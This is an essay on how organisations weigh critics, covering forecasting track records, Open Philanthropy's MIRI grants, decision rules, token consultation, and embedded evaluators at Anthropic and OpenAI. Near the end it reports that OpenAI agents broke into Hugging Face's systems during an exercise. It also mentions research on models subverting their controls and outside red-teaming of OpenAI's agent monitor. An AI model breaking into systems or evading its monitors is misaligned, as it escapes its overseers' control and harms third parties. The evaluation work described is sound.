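| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Someone who began by trusting the two groups equally could use these figures to work out new weights. If the four outcomes were independent, each group's probabilities could be multiplied together. The experts' product is about 65 times the superforecasters', which would give the experts more than 98% of the weight. But the outcomes weren't independent, because faster-than-expected progress in language models affected all four. Treating them as a single surprise, and using each group's average probability, gives the experts about 72%. Anyone who weights people by accuracy therefore has to decide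 how many of their successes were independent.

The experts' advantage also didn't extend to every subject. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, experts more so. The median superforecaster had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert had expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts may simply expect their own subject to advance quickly, which was right for AI but wrong for hydrogen.

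Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between the groups in the tournament. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, while the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. But the median was no more accurate than extending existing trends, and individual forecasters were less accurate than those trend projections.

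Later evidence comes from a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, analysed the results with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest. Most forecasters were worried about AI, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Some of their predictions were very accurate. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But they underestimated progress on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%.

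They were less accurate about revenue and public opinion than about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

The survey suggests that worried people can forecast AI benchmarks well, but it had no sceptical group for comparison. Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

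### Whether short-run accuracy should decide

The Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risks, and all the correlations were close to zero. So far, a group can't use accuracy on questions about the next three years to decide whose view of extinction to trust.

Thirty-eight questions are too few to rule out a modest link, and more will resolve in 2030. One of those is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

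But a link might be weak even with thousands of questions, because people can agree about AI progress and disagree about the danger, as the two camps in the 2023 study did. A test score in 2025 is very weak evidence of what would happen once AI could outperform people at most work.

A group should therefore use a critic's track record to judge only the claims it bears on, not to accept or reject everything the critic says. If a critic says a safeguard is unnecessary because AI won't be able to do advanced mathematics for decades, the group should discard that argument because events have refuted it, even if the critic is a superforecaster. If the same critic says that governments would shut down a dangerous system in time, the mathematics results give no reason to ignore that argument.

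### Reviewing the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

In 2016, Open Philanthropy was deciding how much to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that worked mainly on abstract problems about how a very capable machine should reason. Few people knew the subject well enough to judge MIRI's work, and many of those who did had connections to MIRI.

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its five best recent results, favouring newer staff to show what an additional employee might contribute and to avoid work done jointly with Paul Christiano, one of the funder's advisers. Christiano, Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt were the internal reviewers, and two of them read each of four papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed the same papers externally. The fifth result was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel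 Dewey, a member of staff, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research plans, and the staff and advisers then met for a day.

The review form in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) separated three questions that people often treat as one: whether the obstacle MIRI described was real, how far the paper would overcome it if so, and whether another approach would work better. Advisers also had to say how the work was most likely to prove relevant to AI safety and how it was most likely to prove irrelevant, so sceptics had to consider how they might be wrong.

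The reviewers found most of the papers competent but unimpressive. The exception was a paper on how a program could check proofs about later versions of itself. Its outside reviewer thought only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project. The funder's advisers compared all the work they reviewed to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, produced transformative AI within 20 years.

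MIRI's director was Nate Soares, who would later argue for keeping interpretability research secret. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, answered the reviewers point by point, and his replies show how differently a group may need to treat objections that all sound negative:

- An outside reviewer wanted natural examples in which MIRI's method worked and earlier ones didn't. Soares agreed that this was a weakness.
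- An adviser suggested that a machine could avoid the problem of trusting itself by improving one part at a time. Soares replied that MIRI had tried this and it hadn't helped.
- Reviewers complained that one algorithm would take impossibly long to run. Soares accepted this but said that MIRI wasn't looking for a practical algorithm. Existing ideal methods couldn't be computed at all, so he regarded a very slow one as progress.
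- An adviser doubted that real AI systems would reason by proving theorems. Soares also expected them to use rules of thumb, but thought that researchers still needed to know which kinds of self-reference were reliable.

The group can accept the first objection and ask for evidence on the second. The third is correct but matters only to someone who wanted a usable program. The fourth depends on what future AI will be like, which no review could settle. Soares thought the underlying disagreement was about how hard it would be to make very capable AI safe without a theory of its reasoning, and how much basic research could influence which kind of AI came first. These cruxes were more useful to the funder than another opinion on the mathematics.

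Before sending out the papers, Open Philanthropy also asked Soares to predict the reviews. For one paper, he gave a 20% chance that outside reviewers would call it good, 60% that they would call it "meh" and 20% that they would call it bad. He put the chance of "good" at 8% for another paper and at only 10% for the one on self-checking programs, which its outside reviewer ended up liking.

These predictions affect how much a lukewarm review should count. MIRI said that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. Suppose, with invented figures, that valuable work gets a lukewarm review 75% of the time and worthless work gets one 85% of the time. A funder who initially saw a 20% chance that the work was valuable should lower that estimate only to about 18% after a lukewarm review. But any group could protect itself from criticism by saying that outsiders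 won't understand its work, so the funder needed its own reason to believe that valuable work would often get lukewarm reviews. Dewey's 100 hours and the day-long meeting were a reasonable way to look for one.

### How one favourable review changed the grant

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal, after deciding against $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest to date. Open Philanthropy still had strong reservations about the research, but it doubted its own assessment, valued a different way of thinking and wanted to recognise MIRI's early work on the problem of giving AI the right values. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

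The funder noted that Christiano had thought about these subjects for longer than its other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. His optimism could reflect deeper understanding or selection, since people who find a subject unpromising usually stop thinking about it. Experience is a reason to examine someone's arguments more closely, but it is weaker evidence for their conclusion than it may seem.

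Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of safety. This was a claim that MIRI did harm, whereas most of the reviewers' objections implied only that its research was of little use. It got less outside scrutiny than the other objections because the outside reviewers assessed mathematics and could not test it systematically. A survey of AI researchers who had come across MIRI would have been more relevant.

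A year later, Open Philanthropy (2017) gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. The main reason was a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", which concerns how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical after weighing its advisers' opinions, but it now saw a stronger case that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made other grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement.

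The funder had a good reason to respond to that review, even though a majority vote would have ignored it and an average would have barely moved. Suppose successful research would be worth 50 times its cost. At a 1% chance of success, the expected benefit is half the cost, and at 3% it is one and a half times the cost. In both cases, most advisers could correctly say that the work would probably fail. One well-informed supporter can therefore justify a gamble with a limited cost and a very large possible benefit. A well-informed critic deserves similar attention when the possible loss is very large, as with the release of a dangerous model.

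But a funder that keeps looking for a supporter will probably find one. If each outstanding researcher has a 5% chance of being enthusiastic about a worthless project, asking 20 of them gives a 64% chance of finding at least one enthusiast. This is a form of the unilateralist's curse, with reviewers in place of actors. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had not previously found anyone so well qualified who was comparably excited, but its account omits how many people it had asked. Readers need that number to judge how surprising the favourable review was.

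### Decision rules and the lone critic

After weighing the objections, the group still needs a rule for deciding. Suppose eight of nine advisers estimate a 1% chance that a plan will do serious harm, and the ninth estimates 60%. The table shows the decision under each of four rules, and the consequences if the lone critic is right or mistaken.

| Rule | Decision | If the critic is right | If the critic is mistaken |
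|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead if most advisers say less than 5% | Go ahead | The harm happens | A good plan survives |
| Go ahead if the average is below 5% | Stop, since the average is 7.6% | The group avoids the harm | The group loses a good plan |
| Stop if anyone objects | Stop | The group avoids the harm | The group loses a good plan |
| Go ahead if the average is below 10% for a reversible act, or 2% for an irreversible one | Go ahead only if the act is reversible | Any harm comes from an act the group can undo | The group loses a good plan only if it was irreversible |

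If estimates are averaged, a lone critic can stop the plan only by giving a high enough estimate of harm. An estimate of 30% would bring the average to 4.2%, and the plan would go ahead. A critic who knows the rule therefore has a reason to exaggerate. The median removes that incentive, but it also gives the critic no influence. The geometric mean of odds gives the critic almost as little in this case. It comes to 1.7%, and the critic would have to be more than 99.99% sure of harm to push it above 5%.

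None of these rules can tell a correct critic from a mistaken one, because both give the same number. Only the critic's reasons can do that, so the group should examine them before it applies a rule. How much trouble it should take depends on the stakes. Let q be the group's own estimate of the chance that the objection is right. If it is right, going ahead causes a loss H, and if it is wrong, going ahead brings a benefit B. Dropping the plan is better than going ahead when

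qH > (1 − q)B.

If H is 20 times B, the group should drop the plan once q is above about 5%, even if the objection is probably wrong. If H equals B, it should drop the plan only when the objection is more likely right than wrong.

Often the group can also wait and find out whether the objection is right. Suppose the benefit is 100, the possible loss is 2,000 and q, the chance that the objection is right, is 3%. Going ahead at once is worth 97 − 60, or 37. If a month of testing would settle the objection and reduce the value by 10, waiting is worth 97 − 10, or 87. If the group could undo most of the damage, so that the loss was only 100, going ahead would be worth 94, which is more than waiting. The group therefore needs more evidence before an irreversible act, because it can't use what it learns afterwards to correct the mistake.

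The higher bar can hold back good plans if people forget that delay may also cause irreversible harm. Semmelweis's patients, for example, couldn't wait for his colleagues to finish examining their objections. When the group considers waiting, it should therefore count any harm the plan would have prevented, and it should set a date on which it will decide even if the critic is still unconvinced.

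Sometimes the group can make its action easier to reverse. In 2016 Open Philanthropy funded MIRI for one year and said it was unlikely to keep renewing the grant beyond two or three years without a stronger case for the research. This limited how much money it would lose if its sceptical advisers were right, and gave MIRI time to show it if they were wrong. A company can similarly offer a model through a service that it can switch off. It can't take back copies that people have downloaded, so it should settle any serious objection before making the model available for download.

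## When consultation only lends legitimacy

A group that examines its critics' objections and goes ahead anyway can look, from outside, just like a group that never intended to change its plan, because both can truthfully say they consulted experts. If the experts' answers could not have affected the decision, the group is only using their reputation to make its plan look legitimate.

### How a consultation becomes a formality

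Organisers can end up using consultation only for legitimacy without meaning to deceive anyone. In a hypothetical case, a company decides in spring to release a model in autumn, hires a sales team and promises customers a date. In late summer somebody notices that no outsider has looked at the plan, so the company invites ten experts to comment. Moving the date would now be expensive, so the company asks them about the wording of a warning to users, which it can still change. Several experts comment on the wording and add that the company shouldn't release the model at all. The company rewrites the warning and thanks all ten by name in its announcement. Its staff are busy with the launch, and nobody replies to the experts who opposed the release.

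Every sentence in that announcement may be accurate, but readers will probably conclude that ten experts examined the release and found it acceptable. How much the consultation should reassure them depends on how willing the company was to act on the experts' objections. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all release plans are good, and that critics advise against 80% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. If the company always follows their advice, 80% of the plans that go ahead will be good. If it never does, the figure stays at 50%, no matter how many critics it asks or how distinguished they are. Following their advice one time in ten raises the figure only to about 52%.

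### Arnstein's ladder and Selznick's co-optation

Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation for the US housing department, wrote the classic account of this problem. Arnstein's *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) arranges the ways in which officials involve the public on eight rungs, according to how much power people have over the result:

- Manipulation and therapy are at the bottom. Arnstein called them "non-participation", because the officials' real aim is to "educate" or "cure" the people who take part.
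- Informing, consultation and placation are forms of "tokenism". People can hear and be heard, but they can't make sure that anyone acts on what they say.
- Partnership, delegated power and citizen control give people real power, from a share in negotiating a decision to full charge of a programme.

Arnstein thought asking for people's opinions could be a legitimate step towards fuller participation. But in a passage reprinted in Connection Newspapers' *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, she called consultation on its own "still a sham since it offers no assurance" that anyone will take people's concerns into account. She also warned that people have little influence if officials inform them late in the planning. Placation goes slightly further by putting a few handpicked members on a board. Coventry City Council's *Arnstein Ladder of Participation* describes these members as free to advise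 or plan "ad infinitum", but officials still judge the advice.

As Arnstein put it, participation without a shift in power lets officials "claim that all sides were considered" while only some sides benefit. She illustrated the point with a French student poster that conjugates "to participate" until the last line, which reads "They profit".

Philip Selznick had studied a related process, co-optation, in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) was a federal agency that built dams and promoted farming in a poor region of the American South. Selznick defined co-optation as an organisation taking outsiders into its leadership or policy-making to head off a threat to its stability or existence. DocMcKee's *Cooptation* still defines the term in much the same way.

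Selznick distinguished two kinds of co-optation. In formal co-optation, an organisation gives people public positions and a share of the responsibility, but keeps the power. The TVA did this with local citizens' associations. In informal co-optation, an organisation quietly lets a group that could hurt it influence what it does. The TVA let established farming interests influence its agricultural programme in this way, and its policy changed as a result. *Power Plays*, a later history of the agency, stresses political conflict and "ruthless domination" in its early years, so co-optation is probably only part of the explanation. The distinction is still useful because it implies that the people who changed a decision may not be on the published list of advisers.

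Arnstein's ladder can't tell an honest consultation from an empty one, since an organiser who keeps the final decision stays below "partnership" either way. Outsiders need something else to look for, and they can ask four questions:

1. Could the answer still have changed the decision? The dates help here, as does the question put to the critics. An organiser who asked how to do something, after announcing that it would do it, was not consulting anyone about whether to.
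2. Did the organiser publish the objections? A summary that mentions "valuable feedback" doesn't count, because readers can't tell whether the feedback was about commas or catastrophe.
3. Did the organiser answer each one? It can answer fifty people who make the same point once, but the answer has to address the point.
4. Could the critics withdraw their names? If they could have left publicly and didn't, their continued presence carries some information.

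An organiser could publish and answer every objection to a decision it made months earlier, so the most important question is whether critics could have changed the decision. This is also the hardest question to settle, because nobody can rerun the decision with different advice, but a long record of consultations helps. If honest consultations changed the plan one time in ten, ten in a row would produce no change 35% of the time, and forty in a row would produce none less than 2% of the time.

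### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The European Commission wanted a voluntary code of practice to help these companies comply. It appointed 13 experts to draft the code from September 2024 and let some 1,000 participants send feedback (Euronews, 2025).

The European Commission divided the participants into four working groups, which would meet online for three rounds of drafting. Participants could comment in the meetings or in writing within two weeks. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025), the experts presented a first draft on 14 November 2024, with open questions for the participants. The Commission asked for comments by 28 November. If the participants had been split evenly across the groups, each would have had 29 seconds to speak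 in a two-hour meeting, so anyone with a separate meeting had a large advantage.

The European Commission offered providers of general-purpose models dedicated workshops in addition to the working groups. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the process through interviews and lobbying papers, and concluded in April 2025 that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and weakened the rules. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta attacked the second draft as "regulatory overreach". Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025) describes a complaint to the European Ombudsman that the two groups prepared in June, alleging that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code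 of Conduct* (2025), the groups also complained that the Commission had not responded to them.

Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a more specific charge that June in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. They alleged that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access as the work neared its end. If so, those companies gained more than extra time, because whoever comments last can undo changes that others won earlier.

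The Commission had a reasonable case for talking to the companies separately, because they would have to follow the code and they know which tests are practical. The process also had defenders outside industry. BEUC's *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), from a European consumer group that had taken part since September, praised the chairs for their openness and thanked them for a workshop with civil-society organisations. The closest thing to an official answer on access is the Commission's published account of the procedure, which says that everyone could join the working groups and that the chairs planned to invite civil society to further discussions. This shows that critics had access, but not that their access was as good as the companies'.

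The drafters gave a fuller answer to an objection about content. Their third draft, published in March 2025, moved several risks into an appendix of voluntary measures. Participants from civil society objected in an open letter, 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), that these risks included threats to fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters explained that businesses use general-purpose models in many ways unknown to the developers, so the businesses that build the applications should be responsible when those applications infringe people's rights.

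The final code was a compromise. The list of risks that every developer must assess still leaves out fundamental rights, but developers must also consider a broad set of factors and list other possible systemic risks from their models. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that industry groups still found the code too restrictive, while civil-society and safety advocates thought the drafters had deferred too much to the companies. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright in the final draft.

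The answers could therefore still change the text, and some did. No one asked the participants whether there should be a code, but the Act had already settled that. Critics published their main objections themselves, while Meta's paper reached the public through campaigners. In Digital Watch Observatory's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the drafters describe three rounds of feedback as "insightful and instructive", which doesn't respond to any particular critic. Their reasoning on fundamental rights, however, did answer a real objection.

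A charity can publicly disown a draft, as some nearly did, but it can't easily remove itself from the count of "around 1000 stakeholders", which also includes Meta. Selznick's two kinds of co-optation fit this case rather well. The Commission needed the companies more than it needed the charities, because a voluntary code achieves little if the main developers refuse to sign it, while a charity could withhold only its approval.

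### OpenAI's council on well-being

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI introduced eight outside advisers on mental health and technology. *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes their role as advising the company, posing questions and helping to define healthy interactions with AI for people of all ages. OpenAI had already consulted many of them informally, for example about parental controls. Its earlier post, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, had explained that the council would advise but that OpenAI "remains accountable for the choices we make", which fairly describes consultation and makes clear that the council had no veto.

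But as OpenAI announced the council, Sam Altman made public a major decision on its subject, saying on X that ChatGPT would begin to allow more adult content, including erotica (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI establishes eight-member wellness council to guide healthy AI interactions*). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, he had not told his own staff.

According to The Decoder's summary of a later Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI briefed the council on its planned "adult mode" in January 2026, and the members unanimously opposed it. They argued that erotica from a chatbot could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways around the age checks. One warned of a "sexy suicide coach". Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* also relays the Journal's reporting on the council's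 opposition, so both accounts depend on the Journal's sources.

The members had good reason to worry about age checks. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's age-detection system misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time. At that rate, it would let through about 12 million of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly users under 18. OpenAI had planned to launch the mode at the start of 2026 but postponed it indefinitely, saying it was still coming. A spokesperson told the Journal that the mode would produce smut, not pornography, and Engadget adds that it would produce only text.

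Altman had announced the adult mode three months before the January briefing, so the council was commenting on an existing plan. The postponement shows that OpenAI could still change the date, but the faulty age checks would explain the delay even without the council's objection. The public learned of that objection from a newspaper, not from OpenAI. The spokesperson described how explicit the mode would be, which didn't address the advisers' worries about dependence and children gaining access.

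OpenAI had also introduced the members by name as experts who would help guide its work on ChatGPT. A parent who knew only that would probably assume the members were comfortable with the company's plans, when all of them opposed a prominent part of those plans. A statement that advising doesn't mean endorsing, like the one OpenAI printed for its GPT-4 testers, would at least protect the members' reputations.

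This looks more like legitimation than the drafting of the EU code does. It isn't a pure case, because neither account suggests that OpenAI claimed the council's approval for the adult mode. Someone on the council may also have influenced other products without newspapers reporting it.

### When critics lose fairly

OpenAI could still have been right about adult content. Altman's stated aim was to "treat adult users like adults". Someone can accept that a few people would become dependent on an erotic chatbot and still believe that adults should decide for themselves. OpenAI picked the council for its knowledge of psychological harm, which doesn't make its members experts on how much freedom adults should have. Eight people from neighbouring fields are also likely to make similar mistakes, so their unanimity is weaker evidence. A defender of adult mode would still have to address the point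 about children.

Arnstein's ladder ranks how much power people have, not how good the resulting decisions are. When officials are about to demolish a street, its tenants have a claim to power that an outside adviser on a product may not have. Giving critics more power can also block good plans, as in the earlier model, where giving each of five people a veto stopped more than half of them.

A decision-maker owes its critics a reason they can argue with. The EU code's drafters gave one when they said that developers can't know what others will do with a model. Critics could then reply that the argument doesn't cover harms a developer can easily foresee, such as when a model readily produces sexual images of children. Public reasons also help whoever later revises the rule, after events have tested those reasons. And they put some pressure on the decision-maker at the time, because signing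 one's name to a bad argument is embarrassing.

### Committing in advance and publishing dissent

A group that decides beforehand what would change its mind can also publish those conditions. OpenAI could have announced in October 2025 that it would not launch an adult mode while its age checks let through more than, say, 1% of minors. The reported figure of 12% would then have ruled out a launch for the time being, and nobody would have had to guess why it was delayed. A company might still choose a bad threshold or find a way to game the measurement. It might also withdraw the commitment, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, but everyone could see which commitment it had dropped.

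When an objection doesn't involve a number, a company can commit to a procedure. For instance, it could promise that if most of its advisers oppose a product, the board will decide instead of the product team and will publish its reasons.

Publishing dissent is easier. A company could print its advisers' dissents beside the decision, as the organisers of a Delphi panel can, and add its reply underneath. Advisers may write to impress the public, or be less candid if they know that outsiders will read their views. If product plans are confidential, the company could still publish a count. "All eight advisers opposed this" reveals no trade secrets, and ChatGPT's users would have learned a good deal from it.

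### Putting evaluators inside the laboratory

Advisers mostly judge what a company chooses to show them. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access to its systems and staff, can look for things the company didn't think to mention. Like hired testers, embedded evaluators aren't necessarily critics, but they can give critics facts.

Until recently, outside testers had much less freedom than that. METR (2026) noted at the top of its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity exercise. Three outside researchers investigated, two of them from METR. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent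 at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had six days on site in total and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in a September essay that laboratories bring in embedded evaluators, and pledged that Anthropic would. Altman then promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI on 12 September. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". At the end of the month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to independent outside auditors.

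The negotiations were harder than the promises suggested. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it removed confidential information and did not seek approval over the full text.

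### What Anthropic and OpenAI have carried out

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models as off limits. Anthropic said it can't veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can insist on narrowly defined redactions, but METR can dispute them in public without revealing what they cover. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that the company compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. The comparison slightly overstates METR's independence, since a bank can't choose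 its regulator.

METR is the only evaluator with that much freedom. Anthropic is setting up three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, began in that tier by reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

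In October, before the programme began, OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety, for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed that. Whoever is right, their former colleagues may now hesitate to talk to evaluators.

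OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares METR's agreement at Anthropic with two of the OpenAI agreements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk teams | Agreed models, periods and questions | A handful of models, selected internal tests and safety documents |
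| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Employees whom OpenAI has approved | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | No veto, and METR can contest redactions publicly | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not because it is unfavourable | Own editorial control, but redactions and nothing on internal-only models |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) aims to learn whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them. Six people for four months is a large improvement on the few days investigators spent on site after the Hugging Face attack. But Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) notes that limits on the evidence Apollo can publish may make it hard for others to check how it reached its conclusions. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally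 confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the pilot's terms. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment and will publicly report which requests OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. Its full, unredacted findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people with power over the company will see what the public can't.

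The other two agreements are narrower or less independent. METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, which OpenAI acknowledged is less than METR had proposed. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi thought this resembled contract work, and relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

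OpenAI has begun the programme it promised but has not given assessors employee-like access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and only two seem free to talk to employees. Korbak called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retreat from quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objected that the company has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. This is a strong reason not to call the programme an independent audit, but the findings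 can still have value, particularly if the assessors use their right to explain what they couldn't check.

Some results have already appeared outside the new agreements. METR reports that in an October exercise, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. A critic of a release could use findings like these.

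However, none of the agreements gives an evaluator a say in whether a company releases a model, and Zvi observes that none of OpenAI's four covers whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. An evaluator could find and publish a serious fault, and the company could still release the model. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment for early 2027, including information on how test results affect release decisions. If the assessment happens and has enough access, outsiders may be able to see whether a bad result has ever stopped a release.
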